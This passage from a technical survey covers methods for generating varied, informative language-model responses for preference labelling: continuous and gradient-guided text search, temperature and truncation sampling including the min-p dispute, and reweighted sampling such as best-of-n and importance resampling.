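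The weights λᵢ are never negative and change during the search. While the text breaks a constraint, that constraint's weight grows, so the gradient pushes harder towards satisfying it. Once the text meets the constraint, the weight falls towards zero. When every weight reaches zero, only the language model's term remains. The developer therefore doesn't have to fix the relative weight of, say, positive sentiment and fluency in advance.

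Each update changes the embeddings e as follows:

e ← Proj(e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) ξ)

Here η is the step size, ξ is fresh random noise and β sets the amount of noise. Gradient descent with this kind of noise is called Langevin dynamics. MuCoLa starts with a large β so that the text changes a lot, then reduces β. Proj replaces each resulting vector with the nearest token embedding. When Kumar and colleagues left this step out, most of the low-energy results were garbled.

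Rounding after every small step kept the earlier three-token search stuck at A. Noise can carry MuCoLa past the midpoint between two tokens, but the search still doesn't visit the tokens in the right proportions. If the energy in that example is minus the reward, with η = 0.1 and β = 1, sampling in proportion to exp(reward) would give A 91% of the time and B and C about 4.5% each. With rounding, the search instead spends about 71% of its time at A, 10% at B and 19% at C. C is far from the other tokens, so the search rarely reaches it but then takes a long time to leave.

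### What MuCoLa achieved and cost

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa on GPT-2 Large. For toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. For sentiment, they generated 20 continuations for each of 15 prompts. The table compares MuCoLa with unconstrained GPT-2 and DExperts, a strong method that adjusts the logits with two auxiliary language models. The sentiment rows are for 20-token outputs, and MuCoLa used two sentiment classifiers.

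| Task and method | Constraint result | Perplexity | Distinct token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, GPT-2 | 52% of prompts gave a toxic continuation | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, DExperts | 12% | 38.2 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity, MuCoLa | 9% | 29.9 | 0.82 |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 61% positive | 38.6 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, DExperts | 95% positive | 55.4 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment, MuCoLa | 96% positive | 28.9 | 0.77 |

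Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and Kumar and colleagues wanted it to stay close to the value for unconstrained text. The last column shows the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens relative to length, so a higher number means more variety. In a third test, outputs had to contain four or five given words. MuCoLa included all of them 99.7% of the time, compared with 94.5% for COLD. Human raters found MuCoLa's outputs more fluent than COLD's but less fluent than those of the best baseline.

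These are good results for control, but the sentiment test is less encouraging for exploration. MuCoLa's text was more predictable and less varied than ordinary GPT-2 samples. Kumar and colleagues consider the loss of variety acceptable if the text satisfies the constraint, but a developer looking for unusual answers may disagree. At 50 tokens, many outputs ended in repetition, because MuCoLa searches for probable text and language models often assign high probability to repeated sequences. Reducing β towards zero strengthens this tendency, because the search then settles on low-energy text.

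Kumar and colleagues also found that changing the random start had little or no effect on variety, which came almost entirely from the noise. This suggests that parallel ascents from different starts may not expose different errors. But the finding may not apply to the music proposal, which used only the reward, because MuCoLa's energy also pulls every search towards probable text.

Conflicting constraints are another difficulty. When Kumar and colleagues asked MuCoLa for positive text containing a typically negative word, or negative text containing a typically positive one, it failed about 90% of the time. Such combinations are rare under the policy, which is one reason to explore them.

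MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. It makes up to 250 updates, each with a forward and a backward pass through the networks, and it requires the response length to be set in advance. Every network in the energy must also use the same embedding table as the language model. A reward model built from that language model could meet this condition, and disagreement among several such reward models could serve as a constraint. Kumar and colleagues tested only sentiment, toxicity, keywords and similar controls, so their results do not show whether a reward model would learn anything from the resulting text.

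### Using gradients to suggest real tokens

A search can avoid in-between points altogether by using the gradient only to decide which real token to try. Gibbs with Gradients, a sampler from 2021, does this for discrete data in general. It estimates the effect of every single replacement with the same linear formula as HotFlip, then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(estimated change / 2).

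It next computes the true score R of the new text y′ and accepts the change from y with probability

min(1, exp(R(y′) − R(y)) × q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y)),

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. If the sampler rejects the change, it keeps y. The ratio of the two q terms corrects for some replacements being easier to propose than to reverse. In the long run, the sampler visits each text in proportion to exp(R), even though the linear estimates are wrong.

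In the earlier example, a shortlist of one missed D, the best token. Starting from A, Gibbs with Gradients behaves as follows:

| Replacement for A | Estimated change | True change | Chance of proposal | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2 | −3 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| C | +6 | −3 | 81% | 0.7% |
| D | +2.4 | +0.96 | 13% | 100% |

In the remaining 4% of steps it proposes A again. It wastes most of its proposals on C but moves to D in about eight steps on average. With a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens could have misleadingly high estimates, and it might take much longer to reach a good one. The correction guarantees the right proportions eventually but sets no limit on how long this takes.

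The discrete Langevin sampler, introduced in 2022, can change every position in one step. It gives each position its own probabilities and penalises replacements far from the current token, where linear estimates are least reliable. It can change "New York" to "Los Angeles" without passing through "Los York". But it chooses each replacement as if the other tokens stayed the same, so it can also turn "is true" into "isn't false" when the goal is a denial. The acceptance step can reject that result, but it accepts or rejects all the changes together, so a long response with many simultaneous changes is more likely to stay as it was. Leaving out the acceptance step makes the sampler faster but brings the bias back.

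For preference data, R could be J(y) + λ log ρ(y), the score that rewards informative but plausible text. A sampler would return many responses that score well, whereas a maximiser looks for one. Sampling takes a lot of computation, because each proposal needs gradients at both the old and the new text.

### Diffusion language models

MuCoLa has to round after every step because language models aren't trained on points between tokens. Continuous diffusion models, which are trained on such points, start from random vectors and remove noise from all positions over many steps, until each vector lies near a token's embedding. A developer can add a classifier's gradient at every step, and the model's later steps can pull the vectors back towards plausible text. Diffusion-LM (2022) used this to control the content and grammatical structure of sentences, though it still has to round the vectors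 to tokens at the end.

Masked diffusion models fill in blanks with real tokens, which brings back the original problem that a classifier's gradient can't change a token slightly. *Soft-Di[M]O* addresses this in image generation by passing on the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. According to its analysis, these averages avoid the straight-through bias that persists even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. This helps when a generator is nearly certain of its choice, but exploration often concerns cases where several different tokens are plausible.

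### Searching embeddings without gradients

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes only the start of a response continuous. It adds random noise to the embedding of the most likely first token. The language model processes the resulting vector as if it were a token, then generates the rest of the answer by always choosing the most likely next token, so each vector leads to exactly one answer. Everything after the vector consists of real tokens.

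Small changes to the vector usually leave the answer unchanged, so gradients would help little here too. Zhu and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to predict the score at new points and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the vector with the highest expected improvement over the best score found. Bayesian optimisation works badly in thousands of dimensions, so they search a random 50-dimensional subspace.

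An answer's score combines its log-probability with a check by the same language model. The model reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one, and each candidate that agrees with the new answer gets a point. The search runs for at most four rounds, and most questions need only one or two.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% correctly with this method and no worked examples. The best baseline, which starts answers from the most likely first tokens, reached 73.9%. At least one candidate was correct for 91.8% of the problems, compared with 85.3% for that baseline. Vectors between real tokens therefore seem to lead to some correct answers that real first tokens don't. With worked examples in the prompt, the method took 23 minutes on GSM8K, while the tree-search baseline took 185.

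Making more of the response continuous mostly made the answers worse. GSM8K accuracy without worked examples fell from 79.4% with one optimised embedding to 69.7% with five and 52.2% with twenty. Zhu and colleagues suggest instability or overfitting as the cause.

All their tasks have correct answers, which makes it easy to tell whether variety is useful. When raters compare essays or advice, a different answer isn't necessarily more informative. A developer could replace the correctness check with an acquisition function, but the language model would still have to turn the chosen vector into an answer that differs in the intended way.

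### From an ideal pair to an available one

The query method of Nadagouda and colleagues, called Info-Synth, searches continuously for a whole comparison. Its model of the person explains why the ideal pair has a moderate distance between its items. If w is the person's ideal point, the probability of preferring p to q is

σ((‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (s √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴))),

where σ is the logistic function and s sets the noise. Suppose the current estimate is 0, the person's ideal point is 1 and s is 0.3. A pair at 1 and −1 gets the expected answer 97% of the time. A pair at 0.1 and −0.1 gets it 71% of the time, and so does a pair at 10 and −10. As a rough guide, the best distance from the estimate is the square root of the total variance that remains. Pairs therefore start far apart and move closer together as the learner becomes more certain.

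For text, Info-Synth has to use an existing pair instead of the ideal one. It first filters the pool for pairs whose midpoint and difference are close to the ideal values. An error in the midpoint counts less in dimensions where the learner is still uncertain.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries separately for three people, who had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. Keeping 20% of the pairs after filtering instead of 60% made each choice faster, but the method then took slightly more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. A smaller pool can also limit what the method achieves. In simulations with ten-dimensional data and a pool of 500 items, searching only the nearest neighbours of the ideal items worked as well as a full search, but with 100 items it stopped improving early. Adding new text to the pool would help only if some of it lay near the ideal items.

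The experimenter behind the music project later proposed another way to get well-rated text, without searching a continuous space. The developer trains a language model on lists of responses that people have ranked from best to worst. Given a prompt and the number 1, the model then writes the response that would come first in such a list. This needs neither a separate reward model nor gradients with respect to text, but the experimenter expected that repeatedly requesting a first-place response would often produce answers that were too similar.

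## What happens when the logits are perturbed?

Changing the logits just before sampling each token takes less computation than other ways of varying a model's responses, and the extra computation is usually negligible. The network's weights stay the same, and the text still consists of real tokens. A developer can rescale all the logits, add random noise to them, lower the scores of chosen tokens, or exclude unlikely tokens from sampling.

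### Temperature

Suppose four tokens have logits 4, 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. At temperature 2 they are about 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. The last token becomes more than five times as likely, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent rule that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, which raises small probabilities relative to large ones.

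A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and a higher temperature raises the probability of all of them. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.9 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The sensible token's probability falls to 51% at T = 1.2, 11% at T = 1.5 and 1.3% at T = 2. Real distributions are less even, so the fall is usually slower, but tokens with negligible individual probabilities can still add up to most of the total.

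### Random noise

Gumbel noise, as used in Gumbel-softmax, reproduces ordinary sampling when the program takes the largest noisy logit. To see why, write a Gumbel number as G = −log E, where E is an exponential waiting time with an average of 1. For token i with logit zᵢ,

zᵢ + Gᵢ = −log(Eᵢ / exp(zᵢ)).

The token with the largest noisy logit is therefore the one with the smallest Eᵢ / exp(zᵢ). This quantity is also a waiting time, for an event that happens at the rate wᵢ = exp(zᵢ). The tokens are in a race, and the chance that token i finishes first is

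∫₀^∞ wᵢ exp(−wᵢt) Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−wⱼt) dt = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

which is exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1.

Multiplying the Gumbel noise G by s before adding it to the logits z changes only the temperature. The token with the largest z + sG also has the largest z/s + G, so picking that token is equivalent to ordinary sampling at temperature s. Gumbel noise explores more than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 only if s is above 1, or if the program samples from the noisy logits instead of picking the largest, which adds randomness a second time.

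Noise with a different shape from Gumbel noise changes the distribution over tokens. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, Gaussian noise with the same variance as Gumbel noise leads to the lower-logit token being chosen 29% of the time, compared with 27% under Gumbel noise. If the logits differ by 10, the lower-logit token is chosen about twice in 100 million draws, compared with about 4,500 times. Gaussian noise therefore selects close alternatives slightly more often than Gumbel noise does, and almost never selects distant ones.

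### Drawing distinct responses

Ordinary sampling can return the same response repeatedly. With the four tokens above, two draws at temperature 1 match 55% of the time. Taking the first k tokens to finish the race, instead of only the winner, avoids these repeats. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once one token finishes, the others continue as if they had just started. The first k finishers are therefore a sample without replacement.

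*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) extends this to whole responses with an algorithm called stochastic beam search. In principle, the algorithm adds a separate Gumbel number to the log-probability of every possible response and keeps the k responses with the highest noisy scores. It can do this without listing all 10⁹⁴ sequences because the highest noisy score among responses with the same opening also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by the log-probability of that opening. The algorithm can therefore start with a score for the empty response and work forwards.

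At each step it considers every next token for the partial responses it has kept and draws a noisy score g for each extension. It then adjusts these scores so that the best extension inherits its parent's score G:

g′ = −log(exp(−G) − exp(−Z) + exp(−g)),

where Z is the largest unadjusted score among that parent's extensions. It keeps the k extensions with the highest adjusted scores and repeats. No winner gets lost, because an opening always scores at least as high as any response that begins with it. The method needs about as much computation as k ordinary samples, apart from some overhead.

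Kool and colleagues tested stochastic beam search on 3,003 English sentences, generating 5, 10 or 20 French translations of each. They measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences, and quality by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. For the same variety, stochastic beam search got higher average and best BLEU scores than the alternatives. Ordinary sampling could reach a higher average score, but with less variety, perhaps because it repeated good translations.

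Sampling without replacement prevents exact duplicates, but it can still produce near-copies, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." It is most useful for short outputs, where exact duplicates are common. Long samples at ordinary temperatures seldom match word for word.

### Penalties on tokens already used

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that already appear in the response. This discourages loops within one response but doesn't make separate responses differ. Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues published in 2018, applies penalties across responses. It generates groups of responses in a fixed order and lowers the score of a token if an earlier group used it at the same position.

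Suppose an earlier response used the first of the four tokens above and the penalty is 2. The logits become 2, 3, 1 and 0, and the second token becomes the most likely, with a probability of 64%. The penalty has changed only the wording if the second token is a synonym of the first, but it has damaged the grammar if the sentence needs the first. In the translation experiment, stochastic beam search produced significantly more variety than diverse beam search at the same BLEU score.

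### Why small errors add up

A response can contain hundreds of sampled tokens, and one bad token may spoil it. If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, only 13% of 200-token responses contain no bad tokens, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. At 5%, only about one response in 28,500 contains none. For 20-token responses, the shares with no bad tokens are 82% and 36%, so long responses are much more likely to contain one.

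This calculation treats errors as independent and final. A model may recover from an odd word, but an error can also make the next one more likely, because the model has to continue from it. Kool and colleagues found that their translation model averaged a BLEU score below 10 out of 100 at temperature 1. They attribute this to accumulated errors, since the model had never trained on its own output, and they estimated BLEU at temperatures of 0.5 or less.

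Exploration makes the problem worse, because the draws that need more randomness are often a small minority. *FLEET* (Streltsov and Vitko, 2026) calls these draws branching points and argues that a higher temperature also disturbs all the other tokens. For example, suppose a good but unusual answer requires the less likely of two options at three branching points, and that this option has a probability of 10% each time. The other 200 tokens also have two options each, one of which is an error with a probability of 0.1%. About one response in 1,200 then contains all three of the less likely options and no errors.

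Temperature 2 raises each 10% option to 25%, which makes the right combination 16 times as likely. But it also raises the risk of an error at every other token to 3%, so only about one response in 32,000 succeeds. If the program raises the temperature only at the three branching points, about one response in 78 succeeds.

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed et al., 2025) follows this logic in proposing selective sampling. A small classifier estimates the risk that a high-temperature draw at the current position will cause an error. The program samples at a high temperature if the risk is low and takes the most likely token otherwise. On mathematical problems, this gave a better balance between quality and variety than uniform sampling. However, the classifier learns from problems with checkable answers, which a developer who wants varied essays or advice doesn't have.

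### Removing unlikely tokens

Truncation rules limit errors by setting the probability of some tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction b of the highest one.

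If min-p truncation is applied after temperature, it keeps a token when exp(−gap/T) ≥ b, where the gap is the largest logit minus the token's logit. This is equivalent to a gap of at most T log(1/b). With b = 0.1, the largest allowed gap is 2.3 at T = 1, which keeps the first two of the four tokens in the earlier example, and 4.6 at T = 2, which keeps all four.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model is nearly certain that the next word is "light":

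| Sampling method | "light" | "sunlight" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 3 | 34.4% | 8.1% | 57.5% |
| Temperature 3 with nucleus sampling | 38.2% | 9.0% | 52.8% |
| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0 |

Nucleus sampling adds tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, so on a flat distribution it includes many poor ones. Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, and here it keeps only two. The order of the steps also matters, because min-p with b = 0.1 applied before the temperature would keep only "light", however high the temperature.

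Truncation also limits exploration, because a response that needs a removed token can no longer occur. Rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities can also change how likely the surviving responses are relative to each other, as Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. For example, suppose a response can begin with A or B, each with a probability of 50%. After A there are two continuations, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and after B there are ten of 10% each. Top-k with k = 2 leaves the continuations of A unchanged but keeps only two of the ten continuations of B and gives each of them 50%. A surviving response that begins with B goes from 5% to 25% because the rule removed the other eight continuations. Rescaling whole responses instead of single tokens avoids this but makes sampling harder. In their experiments, Tan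 and colleagues found the token-level rules a close enough approximation for controlling the balance between probability and reward.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. They report these accuracies for Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on GSM8K:

| Method | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
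|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly slows the collapse, but the best result in the table comes from nucleus sampling at the lowest temperature. Nguyen and colleagues also report that min-p still scores 24.6% at T = 3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the other methods they ran at that temperature score below 6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. With min-p at that temperature, the model still seems able to name an option, but not to identify the right one.

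*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found serious problems in the evidence for min-p. The original paper left out a third of the scores from its human study, those for ordinary sampling. It also pooled all conditions into one test, including a setting in which nucleus sampling had a badly chosen threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve separate comparisons of quality and diversity, and only one favoured min-p after correction for multiple tests. In an evaluation judged by a language model, the original paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for nucleus sampling.

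They also ran GSM8K on nine model families and sizes at 31 temperatures. This and a repeat run took about 6,000 hours of processor time. When they tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. In the repeat run, which used a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores and a second human study, and they maintain that min-p is better. The revised ratings for the high-diversity setting of the first study, on a scale from 1 to 10, are more useful than either side's headline:

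| Temperature | Quality: ordinary | Quality: min-p | Diversity: ordinary | Diversity: min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 7.66 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.98 | 7.57 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.57 | 7.43 | 7.66 |

The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the data weakly suggest min-p protects quality at T = 3. But readers did not find the stories clearly more diverse at T = 3 than at T = 1 with either method. Each rating is based on only three stories per condition, so the comparison is weak. Even so, it gives a developer little reason to expect min-p at a high temperature to yield better pairs for raters than ordinary sampling at T = 1.

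### Search with a record of earlier attempts

All these methods generate each response independently of earlier ones. If the first 30 responses to a prompt contain the same mistake, the 31st is as likely to contain it as the first was. FLEET, the method of Streltsov and Vitko, keeps a record of earlier responses and uses it to change the logits.

It first has to find the branching points. At each token it computes the entropy H of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and the varentropy,

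V = Σ p(x) (log p(x) + H)²,

which measures how unevenly the probability is spread. Streltsov and Vitko use both because entropy is also high when the model is only choosing among synonyms. Four equally likely synonyms have a high entropy but a varentropy of zero. So does an even split between "yes" and "no", though, which is a real decision, and a strict threshold on varentropy could miss it.

When both measures are high, FLEET takes the network's hidden state and compares it with the states it has stored. If the cosine similarity to one of them is at least 0.9, it treats the two as the same situation. For each situation it records which tokens it has tried and the average reward of the responses that followed. It then scores every tried token a with

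Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the average reward, P is the model's probability for the token, N is the number of visits to the situation, N(a) is the number of times the search chose a there, and c sets the amount of exploration. The most likely untried tokens count as one joint option. FLEET halves the scores of tried tokens and penalises every tried token that is not the best option. Finally, it takes the token with the highest adjusted logit.

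Suppose the search has visited a situation four times and always chosen the same token, which has a probability of 0.6 and an average reward of 0.25. With c = 1, that token's score is 0.25 + 0.6 × 2/5 = 0.49, or 0.245 after halving. The untried tokens have a combined probability of 0.4 and no reward yet, so they score 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This is higher, so FLEET penalises the familiar token, and the most likely untried one takes its place.

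Streltsov and Vitko compared FLEET with ordinary sampling at a tuned temperature, using Llama 3.2 3B and 32 responses per problem. FLEET solved 147 of 222 easy programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and ordinary sampling solved 133. On GSM8K, where both methods solved over 97% of the problems, FLEET solved only seven more. These runs gave FLEET the true result of each attempt, which isn't available for tasks like writing good advice. But when a reward model supplied the scores instead, FLEET's attempts included a correct program for 154 of the programming tasks, so the gain didn't depend on true results.

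The reward model was much worse at picking out the correct programs. Choosing the response with the highest score solved only 56 tasks, compared with 43 for ordinary sampling, and did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on GSM8K. Streltsov and Vitko suggest that FLEET's responses depart from the style the reward model scores highly. Human labels on these responses could be especially valuable because they would correct the reward model where it is wrong, but Streltsov and Vitko did not collect any. They also did not measure variety directly. FLEET requires access to the model's internal states, sometimes turns less important tokens into gibberish, and may not suit models that reason at length before answering.

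### Wording and ideas

The number of tokens that express an idea determines whether randomness changes the idea or only the wording. If the model answers "yes" with 99% probability and "no" with 1%, temperature 2 raises the probability of "no" to 9%. But if a response has 100 equally likely wordings, of which 99 express one idea and one expresses another, the second idea has a 1% probability at every temperature because the distribution over wordings is flat.

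Temperature can affect whether a model's answer is correct, as well as how it is worded. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the model was right at temperature 0, its success rate fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong at temperature 0, the rate rose to a single peak and then fell, so the model needed some randomness to answer those questions correctly.

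The best temperature varied between questions, which suggests mixing several. The ideal mixture beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sample sizes. But most of this advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues tuned a single temperature to the sample size.

The effects are smaller on open-ended tasks. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 generated ideas into categories. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23, while the same number of human ideas covered 28. The gap between model and human ideas was wider for distinct combinations of categories, with 89 at temperature 1, 97 at 1.5 and 209 for people. At temperature 2, the text was garbled too often to classify.

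Studies have found that temperature has limited effects on wording and style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in English and Czech and found that vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0, with one exception. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between the same two temperatures.

Other measurements are more favourable. In *The Price of Format* (2025), higher temperatures reliably increased variety in meaning, although chat templates, which mark the turns in a conversation, limited the gain. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found gains up to temperature 2, but having the model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave as much variety as having it think in English at temperature 2.

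*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied conversations between models and found that meaning generally moved furthest at intermediate temperatures and less at the highest, where the text may have become too incoherent for the models to develop a new direction. These studies use different models, tasks and measures of variety, so they do not establish one best temperature. Together they suggest that a moderate increase is an easy first step worth trying, although the expected gain in new ideas is small.

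When an idea is spread across many tokens, varying it requires changing the probabilities of whole responses. A sampler can flatten those probabilities directly or mix the logits of two models, while training methods such as Soft Preference Learning aim to make the policy itself produce more varied responses. Developers can't change even the temperature of some models. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting.

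## What does reweighted sampling add, and when does it fail?

Reweighted sampling changes the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. The developer chooses a weight w(y) for every possible response y and tries to draw responses from

π_w(y) = π(y) w(y) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π(y) w(y),

where π is the policy and the normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z exactly for text, because the sum runs over every possible response. But Z cancels when one compares two responses, and the practical methods rely on this.

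The developer chooses the weight according to what they are looking for. The weight w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) favours responses with high reward. Tan and colleagues point out that if π is the original language model, this target is the policy that RLHF with a KL penalty aims for, so reinforcement learning is one way to approximate it. With w(y) = exp(J(y)/λ), where J measures disagreement among reward models, the target favours responses whose labels would be informative for training the reward model. This turns ReQueST's objective, J + λ log ρ, into a distribution to sample from. A weight such as 1/√π(y) favours rare responses.

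Suppose there are only three responses:

| Response | Policy | Weight | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 1.46, which is Z. The rare response should appear about fourteen times as often as it does under the policy.

Favouring reward makes the text less plausible. The logarithm of the reward-weighted target is log ρ(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant. Tan and colleagues prove that the average of this quantity over a large batch of samples is almost fixed, so a batch with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the original model. At β = 0.1, raising the average reward by 0.1 lowers the average log-probability by about one nat.

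### Ways to draw from the target

Rejection sampling draws a response from the policy and accepts it with probability w(y)/M, where M is at least as large as the largest weight. With M = 20, it accepts the common response 5% of the time, the uncommon one 20% of the time and the rare one always. Accepted responses follow the target exactly, but each takes 13.7 draws on average. A developer also has to know M, and nobody knows the highest score a learned reward model might give to unseen text.

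Importance resampling doesn't need M. It draws a batch from the policy, then picks one response from it with probability proportional to its weight. The result is approximate because the batch may lack responses that the target contains.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This is also a form of reweighting. If F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that score below y, and there are no ties, then the probability of keeping y is

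π(y) × n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

The weight n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it is under the policy. This bound also limits the KL divergence from the policy. F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 for draws from the policy, and log F(y) averages −1/n for the kept response, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and only 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Ties can only reduce the divergence.

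In the example, these methods return the three responses with the following probabilities:

| Method | Draws | Common | Uncommon | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 13.7 on average | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Importance resampling | 10 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| Importance resampling | 100 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| Best-of-n | 10 | 35% | 56% | 10% |

Best-of-ten returns the rare response whenever it appears among the ten draws. But the method ignores the size of the weights, so it returns that response more than twice as often as the target requires.

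### How many draws are enough

Ten draws from the policy miss the rare response about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Reweighting can't select a response that isn't in the batch, so with ten draws it can return the rare response at most about 10% of the time, below the target's 14%.

A common check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where the sums run over the batch. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single response has nearly all the weight. In large batches from the example, it is about a third of the number of draws. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-square divergence between target and policy, a measure of distance that depends heavily on the largest weights.

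ESS can be misleading because it can be higher when the batch has missed the rare response the developer was looking for. A batch of nine common responses and one uncommon one has an ESS of 6.8. Replacing the uncommon response with the rare one lowers the ESS to 2.1. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn about a closely related check, the variance estimated from the samples.

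They also prove a rule for the number of draws. Let D be the KL divergence of the target from the policy,

D = Σ_y π_w(y) log(π_w(y)/π(y)).

About exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under the target accurately, provided the log-ratio in this formula stays close to its mean. With far fewer draws, estimates of some quantities will probably be badly wrong. The result also holds when Z is unknown and the program divides by the sum of the weights.

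The required number of draws, roughly exp(D), grows exponentially as responses get longer. Suppose a response involves 100 independent two-way choices, and the policy takes the first option half the time while the target takes it 70% of the time. Each choice contributes 0.082 nats, so D is 8.2 and exp(D) is about 3,700. With 200 such choices, exp(D) is about 14 million. These estimates are rough. In the 100-choice case, the log-ratio typically varies by 3.9 nats around its mean, which changes the estimate by a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. Calculating the number of draws from the variance would give 2.8 million, but Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar example to show that the variance can greatly overstate the requirement.

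*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough range with an exact condition. As problems get harder, the estimate stays accurate if and only if the number of draws becomes much larger than the ratio π_w(y)/π(y) for nearly all responses y drawn from the target. This ratio is 13.7 for the rare response in the example, so ten draws are too few and a hundred are reasonably good.

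Because D is an average over the whole target, it can be small even when one kind of response needs many draws. In the three-response example, D is only 0.37 nats, which suggests that one or two draws would be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for estimating a rare event's probability with small relative error, which uses the target restricted to that event. For the rare response, the divergence is then log 100, so about 100 draws are needed. In general, if every response of a given kind has the same weight, the number of draws needed is about one divided by the policy's probability for that kind, and a larger weight doesn't reduce it.

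*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions tempering as an alternative to drawing more samples. Tempering brings the target closer to the sampling distribution. In the example, taking the square root of each weight raises the ESS from 34% of the draws to 87%, but it also cuts the rare response's share of the target from 14% to 4%, so the developer samples reliably from a less useful distribution.

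A better remedy is to draw from a different distribution g, such as the same model with another prompt, and correct the weights to w(y)π(y)/g(y). Beh and colleagues show that if the desired kind of response has KL divergence D from g, then g produces it with probability at least exp(−D). At three nats this is 5%, enough for a batch of 100 to contain several, but someone has to find such a g first.

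### Reweighting partial responses

Ordinary importance resampling weights responses only after finishing all of them, so most of its computation goes to text it will discard. Sequential Monte Carlo reweights while the text is still being written. It extends each of K partial responses by one token, weights them, and draws K of them with replacement in proportion to their weights, so promising openings tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. It then repeats these steps for the next token.

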